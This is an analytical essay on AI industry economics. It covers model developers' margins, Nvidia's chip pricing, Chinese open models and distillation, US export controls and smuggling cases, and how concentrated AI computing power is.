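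Anthropic's stock market filing shows a small operating loss, which looks more like a commodity seller's result. But training and research probably took about half of its computing spending, so customers were not forcing its prices down to cost. Anthropic may instead be losing its profit to competition because it has to train a new model every few months to keep its premium. The difference might not matter to shareholders, but it would matter to Nvidia, because a training race leads to more chip orders and a price war might not.

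Anthropic's margins are a poor guide to OpenAI's. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that OpenAI relies more on consumers and pays to serve many free users, while Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and programmers. The cost of serving free users could make OpenAI's margin low even if its paying customers had no good substitute.

Nishball and colleagues wrote in May that "the AI labs are capturing all the value now". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter was $77.5 billion, more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Their argument makes more sense as a claim about who benefits when a chip does more useful work. The table shows the spring 2026 findings of Nishball and colleagues and of Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

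| Layer | Change or estimate |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anthropic's inference margin rose from 38% to between 60% and 70% or slightly more |
| Clouds that resell models | Amazon earned an operating margin of about 55% on Claude through Bedrock |
| Clouds that rent out chips | One-year H100 contracts cost 40% more than in October 2025 |
| Memory makers | Prices rose sixfold in a year |
| Nvidia | System cost per watt rose only from $37.4 to $38.1 with Vera Rubin, while performance per watt more than doubled |
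| TSMC | Prices stayed fairly stable despite a severe shortage |

Nishball and colleagues calculated that a cloud company could earn its usual return by renting out a Vera Rubin GPU for $4.92 an hour. Customers could pay up to $12.25 an hour before an older GPU became better value for training. They thought Nvidia could have raised its system prices by about 40% and still left customers better off than before. Nvidia has since announced some price increases.

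Nvidia has charged less for its chips than it could, which fits poorly with the claim that it wants to reduce developers' profits. Developers who can charge what their answers are worth to customers don't have to lower their prices when chips get cheaper. They or their cloud providers can keep the savings, so Nvidia's pricing probably helped Anthropic's margin more than Anthropic's customers.

Nishball and colleagues expected developers to keep their profits for two reasons. First, they thought open models were noticeably worse at real work and saw no reason for the gap to close soon. Three months later, Cloutier and colleagues, at the same firm, wrote that recent open models could do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's growth, but still thought the outlook for closed developers was better than many people feared. Nishball and colleagues' second reason was that no single developer had enough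 computing power to serve the whole market, so a competitor with an equally good model could not take all of Anthropic's customers. That protection would disappear if chips became plentiful, which is also when the complement argument predicts Nvidia would gain most from cheap models.

### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's orders

Two cheap Chinese models have made Nvidia's investors fear that developers would need fewer chips. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI found that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. In July 2026 Kimi K3 contributed to another sell-off of shares in Nvidia and other chip makers, Axios reported.

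Nvidia's sales kept growing after both scares. Its data centre revenue rose 44%, from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended just before the 2025 sell-off to $51.2 billion three quarters later. After Kimi K3's release, it rose from about $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026 to $107.6 billion in the next. Nvidia also kept increasing its commitments to suppliers, so it was evidently not preparing for a fall in demand.

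Neither model left Nvidia with chips it could not sell in the short term, so the simplest version of the fear was wrong. Huang's claim that cheap models increase chip sales is much harder to test during a shortage, when Nvidia's revenue mostly reflects how quickly its suppliers can expand. Customers had also ordered many of the chips Nvidia sold before the cheap models existed.

R1 is a particularly weak example for Huang's side. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They exaggerate, but if they are even roughly right, people running R1 can't have bought many of the additional chips. R1 could have increased demand indirectly, if other developers learned from it how to build similar models or cut their prices in response.

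Improvements in AI agents are also a better explanation for much of the growth. Nishball and colleagues date the turning point to December 2025, when agents began to work well enough for businesses to rely on them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion by May 2026. Its models were among the most expensive available, so at least some of the new demand came from better AI rather than lower prices. By June, before Kimi K3's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

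The release of Opus 4.5 is a slightly better test of how customers respond to price, because Anthropic cut the price of its top range of models by two-thirds on a known date. Anthropic's revenue then grew almost fivefold in about five months. If price had been the only change, this would mean that demand is extremely responsive to price, far more than it needs to be for cheaper models to help Nvidia. But the new model was also much more useful for long tasks. Because Anthropic gave every customer both the better model and the lower price, researchers can't isolate the effect of price by comparing them with similar customers who got only the better model.

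### How much of this is Nvidia's doing

Nvidia's largest contribution to cheaper AI is probably the improvement in its chips and the software that runs on them. Competitors would have supplied much of the same improvement without Nvidia, since Nishball and colleagues found similar gains for Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Any chip maker would also sell a better chip each year, whatever it thought about developers' profits.

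Nvidia's own open models contributed much less. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14 on November's Intelligence Index, against 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best score from the companies in Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition was 31, for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. The leading open models came mostly from Chinese developers, and American export rules limit what Nvidia can sell them. Open models were also catching up before Nvidia formed its coalition in 2026. Meta's Llama models and then DeepSeek's closed the gap with earlier frontier models, and both companies had their own reasons to publish them.

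Those developers can also learn directly from closed models through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions, recording the answers, and training their own model on them. This can save much of the work of determining what good answers look like. Closed developers can limit distillation, but they can't easily stop it while selling the public access to their models. Distillation would make models more alike even if Nvidia opposed it.

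It is unclear how much distillation helped Kimi K3. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who doubted this because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the answers, train a model and release it. His objection is convincing for Fable 5 but doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models contained "watermarks" of American ones, and he threatened sanctions. Huang told Axios that learning from other AI was "fundamental to intelligence", though he thought companies that broke contracts or violated privacy should face consequences. Huang's defence of distillation supports the complement argument, because distillation spreads the leading developers' work to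 companies that will sell it for less.

Better methods also reduce the cost of matching an older model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year. Some of those methods are public, and researchers who change jobs take unpublished ones with them.

Rivalry among closed developers may matter even more for prices. Within eight days in July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models that cost no more per task than GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2, though the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was much cheaper at $0.04. The three companies were competing on price with GLM-5.2 and with each other.

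Nvidia may have strengthened that rivalry by investing in OpenAI and Anthropic and helping to finance their data centres. With less money, either company might have released fewer models or charged more for them. But Microsoft had backed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had backed Anthropic, before Nvidia put billions into either. Those investors wanted strong developers using their own clouds and chips, and would probably have kept both companies competitive without Nvidia.

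## How chip exports affect competition among model developers

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. The controls affect how many strong competitors OpenAI and Anthropic face and how many customers Nvidia has. Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to compete in China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports the controls.

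### What an exported chip changes

If a Chinese developer buys 100,000 accelerators, it can run more experiments, train a larger model and serve more users, so developers elsewhere face a stronger competitor. If the developer then publishes the model's parameters, American companies such as Fireworks can run the model on chips in the United States. Nvidia may therefore sell chips for the same model twice, first for training in China and later for inference in other countries. If the complement argument is right, Nvidia would want this.

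Export controls affect how good a Chinese model is and how soon it appears, but they do little to stop people from using it once it is public.

If shortages of memory and TSMC capacity limit how many chips Nvidia can make, a chip exported to China may be one that an American customer doesn't get. American developers then wait longer for their own chips and also face stronger Chinese competitors.

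This trade-off disappears if the exported chips already exist, or if Nvidia makes them with production lines and materials that it can't use for newer chips. The H20, a weak accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, came close to meeting the first condition when Nvidia had a stock that it wasn't allowed to ship there. But Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold some of its H20s outside China.

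The H200, a stronger chip from 2024, is a harder case. TSMC makes it on an older process than Vera Rubin, so cancelling H200s would not free up any N3 capacity. But each H200 needs 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while a B200 needs 192 gigabytes and has about 2.3 times the computing power. If memory were the only bottleneck, the memory in 100,000 H200s could instead supply about 73,000 B200s, which together have the computing power of nearly 170,000 H200s. Other buyers would therefore lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that China gained. If the H200s had already been made, other buyers would lose only the chance to buy those chips.

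Once chips are plentiful, American developers will no longer have to wait because of exports, though they will still face the extra competition.

### American rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales of the most powerful accelerators to China. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed under the limits by exchanging data more slowly. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that in October 2023 BIS kept the licence requirement and changed the rules to close loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own accelerators.

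The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, had almost no practical effect. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, it required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the parameters of closed models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

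US policy on chip exports to China changed several times under Trump. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it said Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Kress told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation for this. She estimated that Nvidia could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in a quarter if the political problems were resolved, but Fortune reported that it had sold none to China in the previous quarter.

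In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default. Nvidia had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from those orders. It could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to prevent unauthorised remote use.

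These conditions formally put American buyers first, but the rule allows for "normal lead times", and in a shortage customers may have to wait a long time before their orders count as late. The capacity condition covers foundries but not memory, which is also scarce. The conditions protect only orders for use in the United States, so a developer in Paris or Toronto has no priority over one in Shanghai.

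### China limits its own purchases

American permission did not lead to many sales at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the United States had by then licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers. Washington was not the main obstacle if the three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* are right that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

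China also required import licences. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still set a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. Sending the chips to Hong Kong might have satisfied both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

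Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that would be about 70,000 chips, with about 6% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

In August Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for that quarter, assuming no data centre computing revenue from China. The Chinese sales made up about 2% of its actual revenue. On 17 November Kress said Nvidia had stopped the shipments, and its next forecast included no such sales.

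Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This weakens Huang's argument that Nvidia could keep Chinese programmers on CUDA if Washington let it compete. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from American restrictions not to depend on Nvidia, and the H20 ban of April 2025 probably did make the company look like an unreliable supplier. But China was supporting its own chip industry long before 2022.

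### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting it over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

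Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which depends on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so the rule should cover any serious training run, even one spread over several linked data centres. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

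The rule probably matters more than the H200 decision. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. That is $11–15.5 billion a quarter, roughly five or six times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its best recent quarter. Critics estimate that up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China. They cite its Singapore subsidiary, which reported $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but a customer can pay through Singapore and receive the chips elsewhere. Nvidia's forecasts of zero sales to China are therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on Chinese demand.

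Kress said the rule would not hurt total revenue, because other customers were waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. Her remark was meant to reassure investors, but it also implied that data centres serving Chinese companies had been getting chips that others would have bought. If Nvidia can sell all of those chips to other customers, the controls cost it little for now, and American developers should have a shorter wait for chips.

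The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. American companies are exempt if Nvidia or another exporter reports the shipments. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud. Firmus, which has Nvidia's backstop for up to 170,000 GPUs in Indonesia, appears to need a licence because it is not American. So a rule aimed at Chinese developers may also help the hyperscalers whose power Nvidia has reason to reduce.

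### Huang's argument with Dwarkesh Patel

In April 2026 Huang and Patel argued for more than half an hour about selling chips to China. Patel said he was unsure whether the sales were wise and would argue against them to test Huang's case. He started with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced days earlier. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company was keeping the model from the public while software companies fixed the flaws.

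Patel argued that American companies had reached this point first because they had more computing power, and that their lead gave everyone time to prepare. Chips also matter after training, because running a million copies of a model that can hack is more dangerous than running a thousand. He said that "any marginal compute is helpful", but did not claim that China would become dangerous at a particular number of chips.

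Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" that was abundant in China. He said China made at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, had half of the world's AI researchers, and had empty data centres already connected to power. He argued that its developers could link many weaker chips together and its researchers could find algorithms that needed fewer chips. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to help prevent attacks by agreeing on what not to use AI for.

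Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since neither government could easily check what a model was doing in the other's data centres. The example of the empty data centres also works against Huang. If China has spare electricity and buildings, it lacks chips and could quickly use any that Nvidia sold it.

Huang's other main argument was that programmers rarely leave a computing platform once they have built on it, and he gave Intel's x86 and Arm's processor designs as examples. He therefore feared that Chinese open models would help Huawei sell chips abroad. He blamed policies like the export controls for driving American telecoms equipment makers out of most of the world.

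Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had both sold very good products in China without stopping Chinese companies from making successful cars and phones. He also doubted that customers abroad would choose Chinese chips. Without the most advanced ASML machines, Chinese factories were still using a 7-nanometre process, while Nvidia would soon be several generations ahead. Huang said manufacturing mattered less than design. The transistors in Blackwell were only about 75% better than those in Hopper, the previous generation, but he said Blackwell's overall performance was 50 times higher.

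Even if Huang is right about lock-in, lock-in helps Nvidia more than it protects the United States. As Patel pointed out, a Chinese model that finds flaws in American software is just as dangerous if it runs on Nvidia's hardware. Huang agreed that this would not be good.

Huang complains that export controls hurt chip makers to help model developers. He is partly right, at least when Nvidia has chips to spare. But a government that restricts a dangerous product has to judge how dangerous it is, whichever company loses sales. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips.

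According to Patel, Amodei had compared chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Amodei made a fuller case in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that efficient models did not make chips less important, because developers would spend any savings on training better models. He thought the United States and its allies might gain a long lead if China could not get millions of chips. If China could get them, both sides would have very powerful AI, and China might put more of its AI to military use.

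Patel asked how Huang could say both that Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's better chips and that they would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take the only choice they have, and that his chips were better because they were easier to program. Both claims could be true if that were the only difference, but Nvidia's chips also do more computation. A larger advantage over Huawei's chips strengthens both Huang's argument that China would buy Nvidia's and Patel's argument that they would help Chinese developers catch up.

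### How short of chips China is

Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, which was far more than Anthropic had. Patel replied that Huawei's 910C was only a third to a half as good as an H200 on measures such as speed and memory. An H200 does about as much computation as an H100, so these two statements give a rough estimate of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents.

| Chips Huawei ships | If each equals half an H200 | If each equals a third of an H200 |
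|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 330,000 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 670,000 |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | 1 million |

Even two million Huawei chips would give China less computing power than the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. Huang also cited Huawei's record year as evidence, but Huawei sells phones and telecoms equipment as well, so its total sales are a poor guide to its chip output.

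Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power the United States had. Huang, while arguing that America was safely ahead, said it had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. He was probably exaggerating, but his figure weakened his case even more than Patel's did, because a country so far behind was unlikely to have plenty of chips.

Chinese developers say they are short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on these chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Developers may complain about shortages to excuse their weaker models, but they also have some reason to keep quiet, because Beijing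 wants them to rely on Chinese chips.

The quality of Chinese models supports Huang better. Patel said Nvidia had been more than tripling the computing power it supplied each year. If computing power tripled every year everywhere, a country with a tenth of the leader's would be about two years behind. Most estimates put the best open-weight models, which are mainly Chinese, only three to seven months behind the frontier. Good algorithms probably explain part of the difference, and distillation from American models may explain some too.

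Access to chips abroad may explain another part of Chinese models' strength. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American rules ban from China, but it does not describe these signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the strength of Chinese models is poor evidence that Huawei's chips are good enough to train them.

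The same tripling implies that computing power would grow by almost 10% a month, which gives a rough idea of how much time extra chips could save. If Chinese developers had 1 million H100-equivalents, the 70,000 or so chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October would add 7%, equal to about three weeks of growth. The true gain would be smaller if they were also short of data or researchers. Three weeks could still matter to a whole industry. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public to give software companies that kind of head start.

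### Governments that want their own AI

Several governments want AI computing power within their borders. Nvidia calls this market sovereign AI, and in August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion in revenue from it that fiscal year. The Gulf states are among the most ambitious buyers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Each company's limit equals about 80,000–90,000 H100 chips, or around 7% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of that year.

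Gulf buyers such as G42 and Humain suit Nvidia because they have money and no custom chips of their own. Both companies have developed Arabic-language models, which could compete with American ones for local customers. But neither has enough chips under its export licences to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI is due to use part of a large campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, so some of the chips sold to the Gulf will serve an American developer.

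The United States can still limit these sales. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Officials can make a licence depend on who will use the data centre, which matters more for competition than the country it is in.

Some American politicians want to go further and give domestic buyers a legal right to buy chips first. In 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, but Congress left the act out of the final law. Kress expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028, so a strict version of this rule could stop nearly all sales to the countries it covered. It would not change priority among American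 buyers, so a start-up would still compete with Microsoft for chips.

### Smuggling, Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

Some chips reach China illegally. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $34,000 each, that is fewer than 5,000 chips, far too few to change how Chinese and American developers compare.

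The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company run by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, concern much larger numbers. Tatlow (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* that the company obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them on to unknown locations, probably including some in China. Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted them.

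Chip exports can increase competition among model developers by giving more of them the computing power to train and run advanced models. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", for example, says the Chinese company trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the US export controls of 2022. DeepSeek released the model's weights, which let other companies host it and compete on price. Nvidia may benefit from this kind of competition, since lower model prices can increase use and therefore demand for chips. Export controls can protect American developers by limiting their Chinese rivals' computing power, but they also give Chinese developers a reason to train more efficiently and buy domestic chips.

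When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November, its board said that input from senior government officials had made it confident that he posed no national security risk. Trump wrote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026). Neither statement shows where Megaspeed's chips went. Trump was also not neutral, since he had pushed for Huang's return and owns at least $11 million of Nvidia shares, as China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports.

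Members of both parties responded by urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China. Nvidia's board had set up a committee on export controls and national security while Huang was away. Tatlow suggests Huang may have returned on terms that tie Nvidia more closely to American policy. If Nvidia applied to resume H200 sales, that would be evidence against that reading.

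### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The new limits on renting chips abroad will test how much Chinese developers need Nvidia. Data centres without licences must cut off the developers' access to many of those chips by mid-February 2027. If computing power matters as much as Patel thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind. The effect might not appear until late 2027, because developers will first release models they have already trained. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know how many licences BIS granted and whether developers found other ways to rent chips.

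If Chinese models kept pace, their developers would have to show which chips they had used. Frontier models trained entirely on Huawei's chips would support Huang's claim that China can manage without Nvidia. In that case, the controls would be reducing Nvidia's sales without giving the United States much extra time. Models trained on smuggled or secretly rented Nvidia chips would instead point to poor enforcement.

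Lock-in is easier to test because engineers could run each new Chinese open-weight model on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and measure how much speed it loses on each. Huang's warning would be more credible if models began to run much better on Huawei's chips, and if customers in countries such as India or Saudi Arabia bought those chips when they could have bought Nvidia's.

Nvidia's records could show whether exports make American buyers wait. The company stopped selling H200s to China in November 2026, so it should be possible to trace what happened to the memory and packaging it had set aside for those chips. If Nvidia used them in chips for American customers, the exports had been delaying those orders. If it left them unused or put them into H200s for other countries, American buyers had lost little.

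## What this means for the concentration of AI capability

Export rules, free models and Nvidia's financing affect how many organisations can build or use advanced AI, but they can make one part of the industry more concentrated and another less. Chip supply is concentrated if only a few companies sell accelerators, and ownership of computing power is concentrated if a few companies own most of those accelerators. Use of computing power is concentrated if a few organisations run most of the work on accelerators, whether they own or rent them. Model capability is concentrated if only a few developers have the most capable models.

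A start-up may run a free Chinese model on Nvidia chips rented from Microsoft. It can choose among a dozen similar models but far fewer cloud providers, nearly all of which buy from Nvidia.

### Why a free model still needs chips

Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters. If it is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1,200 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs seven just to hold the model. If Nvidia's margin is 70%, each chip would cost roughly $21,300 and all seven about $150,000, not including the server and electricity.

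Most users of a free model rent access to it instead of running it on their own chips, and the companies that host the model compete to serve them. This competition can push the price of an answer down to the host's costs, but those costs include Nvidia's profit on the chips. The market for models can therefore be very competitive while the market for chips is not.

The number of chips an organisation has also limits how much work it can do with a model. If two organisations download the same model and one has 100 times as many chips, it can run about 100 times as many copies at once. The difference may not matter to someone who wants help with a letter, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants thousands of AI agents to write software or search for security flaws.

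### Who owns computing power and who uses it

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. A monopoly has a share of 100%, so it scores 100², or 10,000. Ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives approximate holdings for the other four hyperscalers. Epoch AI has separate estimates for CoreWeave and for xAI, which now belongs to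 SpaceX.

The table's ownership column shows each company's chips as a share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The use column shows shares of the roughly 16 million that were running, an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that assumes chips take three months to install.

| Company | Share owned, % | Share used, % | Basis for the share used |
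|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 16 | Assumption: five-eighths of its own chips |
| Microsoft | 17 | 4 | Assumption: a quarter of its own chips |
| Amazon | 12.5 | 3 | Assumption: a quarter of its own chips |
| Meta | 11.5 | 12 | Assumption: all of its own chips and a few rented ones |
| Oracle | 5 | 0 | Assumption: it rents out everything |
| CoreWeave | 4 | 0 | Assumption: it rents out everything |
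| SpaceX | 3 | 4 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 0 | 11 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 0 | 7 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Everyone else | 22 | 43 | Remainder |
| **Herfindahl index** | **1,270** | **650** | Assumption: everyone else has 1% each |

Assigning rented chips to their tenants lowers the index from 1,270, the score for about eight equal owners, to 650, the score for about fifteen equal users. The assumption about Google is based on its statement that half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which also serves Gemini to companies. The shares for Microsoft and Amazon are the least certain in the table, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it is unclear how hyperscalers divide their chips between customers and themselves. If both companies used half of their own chips, the index for use would rise to about 730.

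The answer also depends on what counts as the market. Much of the 43% runs recommendation systems, image generators and other programs that don't compete with Claude or GPT. Epoch AI's estimates give an index of about 2,200 for the five frontier developers alone, though five companies with equal shares would score 2,000.

The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than their ownership or use. Nvidia's chips provided about 66% of the computing power and Google's TPUs about 20%. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei split the rest equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is about 4,800.

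Smuggling makes China's share of AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Counting these would raise that share from about 5% to between 7% and 13%, still less than Google's or Microsoft's.

These figures are a year old, and use is probably becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and both grew at that pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If they split it equally, they alone would contribute 800 points to the index at 40% and 3,200 at 80%. Epoch AI calls this projection a naive illustration, and the companies would need enormous amounts of money to keep growing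 so fast.

The index is calculated from market shares, which don't exist for capability, so it cannot measure how concentrated the most capable models are. Public rankings are incomplete because they leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed test results for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The most advanced AI is therefore in fewer hands than the rankings suggest.

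### How far computing power decides who leads

Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but it had the highest-scoring public model in November 2026. SpaceX had so many chips that it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. So having chips was not enough for SpaceX to lead. But Anthropic wanted those chips enough to pay up to $15 billion a year for them and part of a second site, according to Epoch AI.

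Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish similarly said more efficient training could improve a model with the same amount of computing or less.

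An H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with the low-precision numbers that AI often uses. If training ran at 40% of that speed, about 49,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in a month. That many H100s would equal only 4% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. G42 in the United Arab Emirates could do the same training run with the chips its American licence allows.

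Someone who already knows how to train the model could manage with that much computing power, but learning how takes many failed experiments. Training its finished models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If Anthropic's ratio was similar, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations required about 10²⁷ operations of research, equal to half a million H100s running for a month. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of progress to better algorithms, and lists computing power for experiments as one source of them.

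Better algorithms also help followers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 15 months, if it learned the same methods. Distillation could shorten that time.

Some methods help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a new design that saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A small laboratory could read about the design and gain almost nothing from it.

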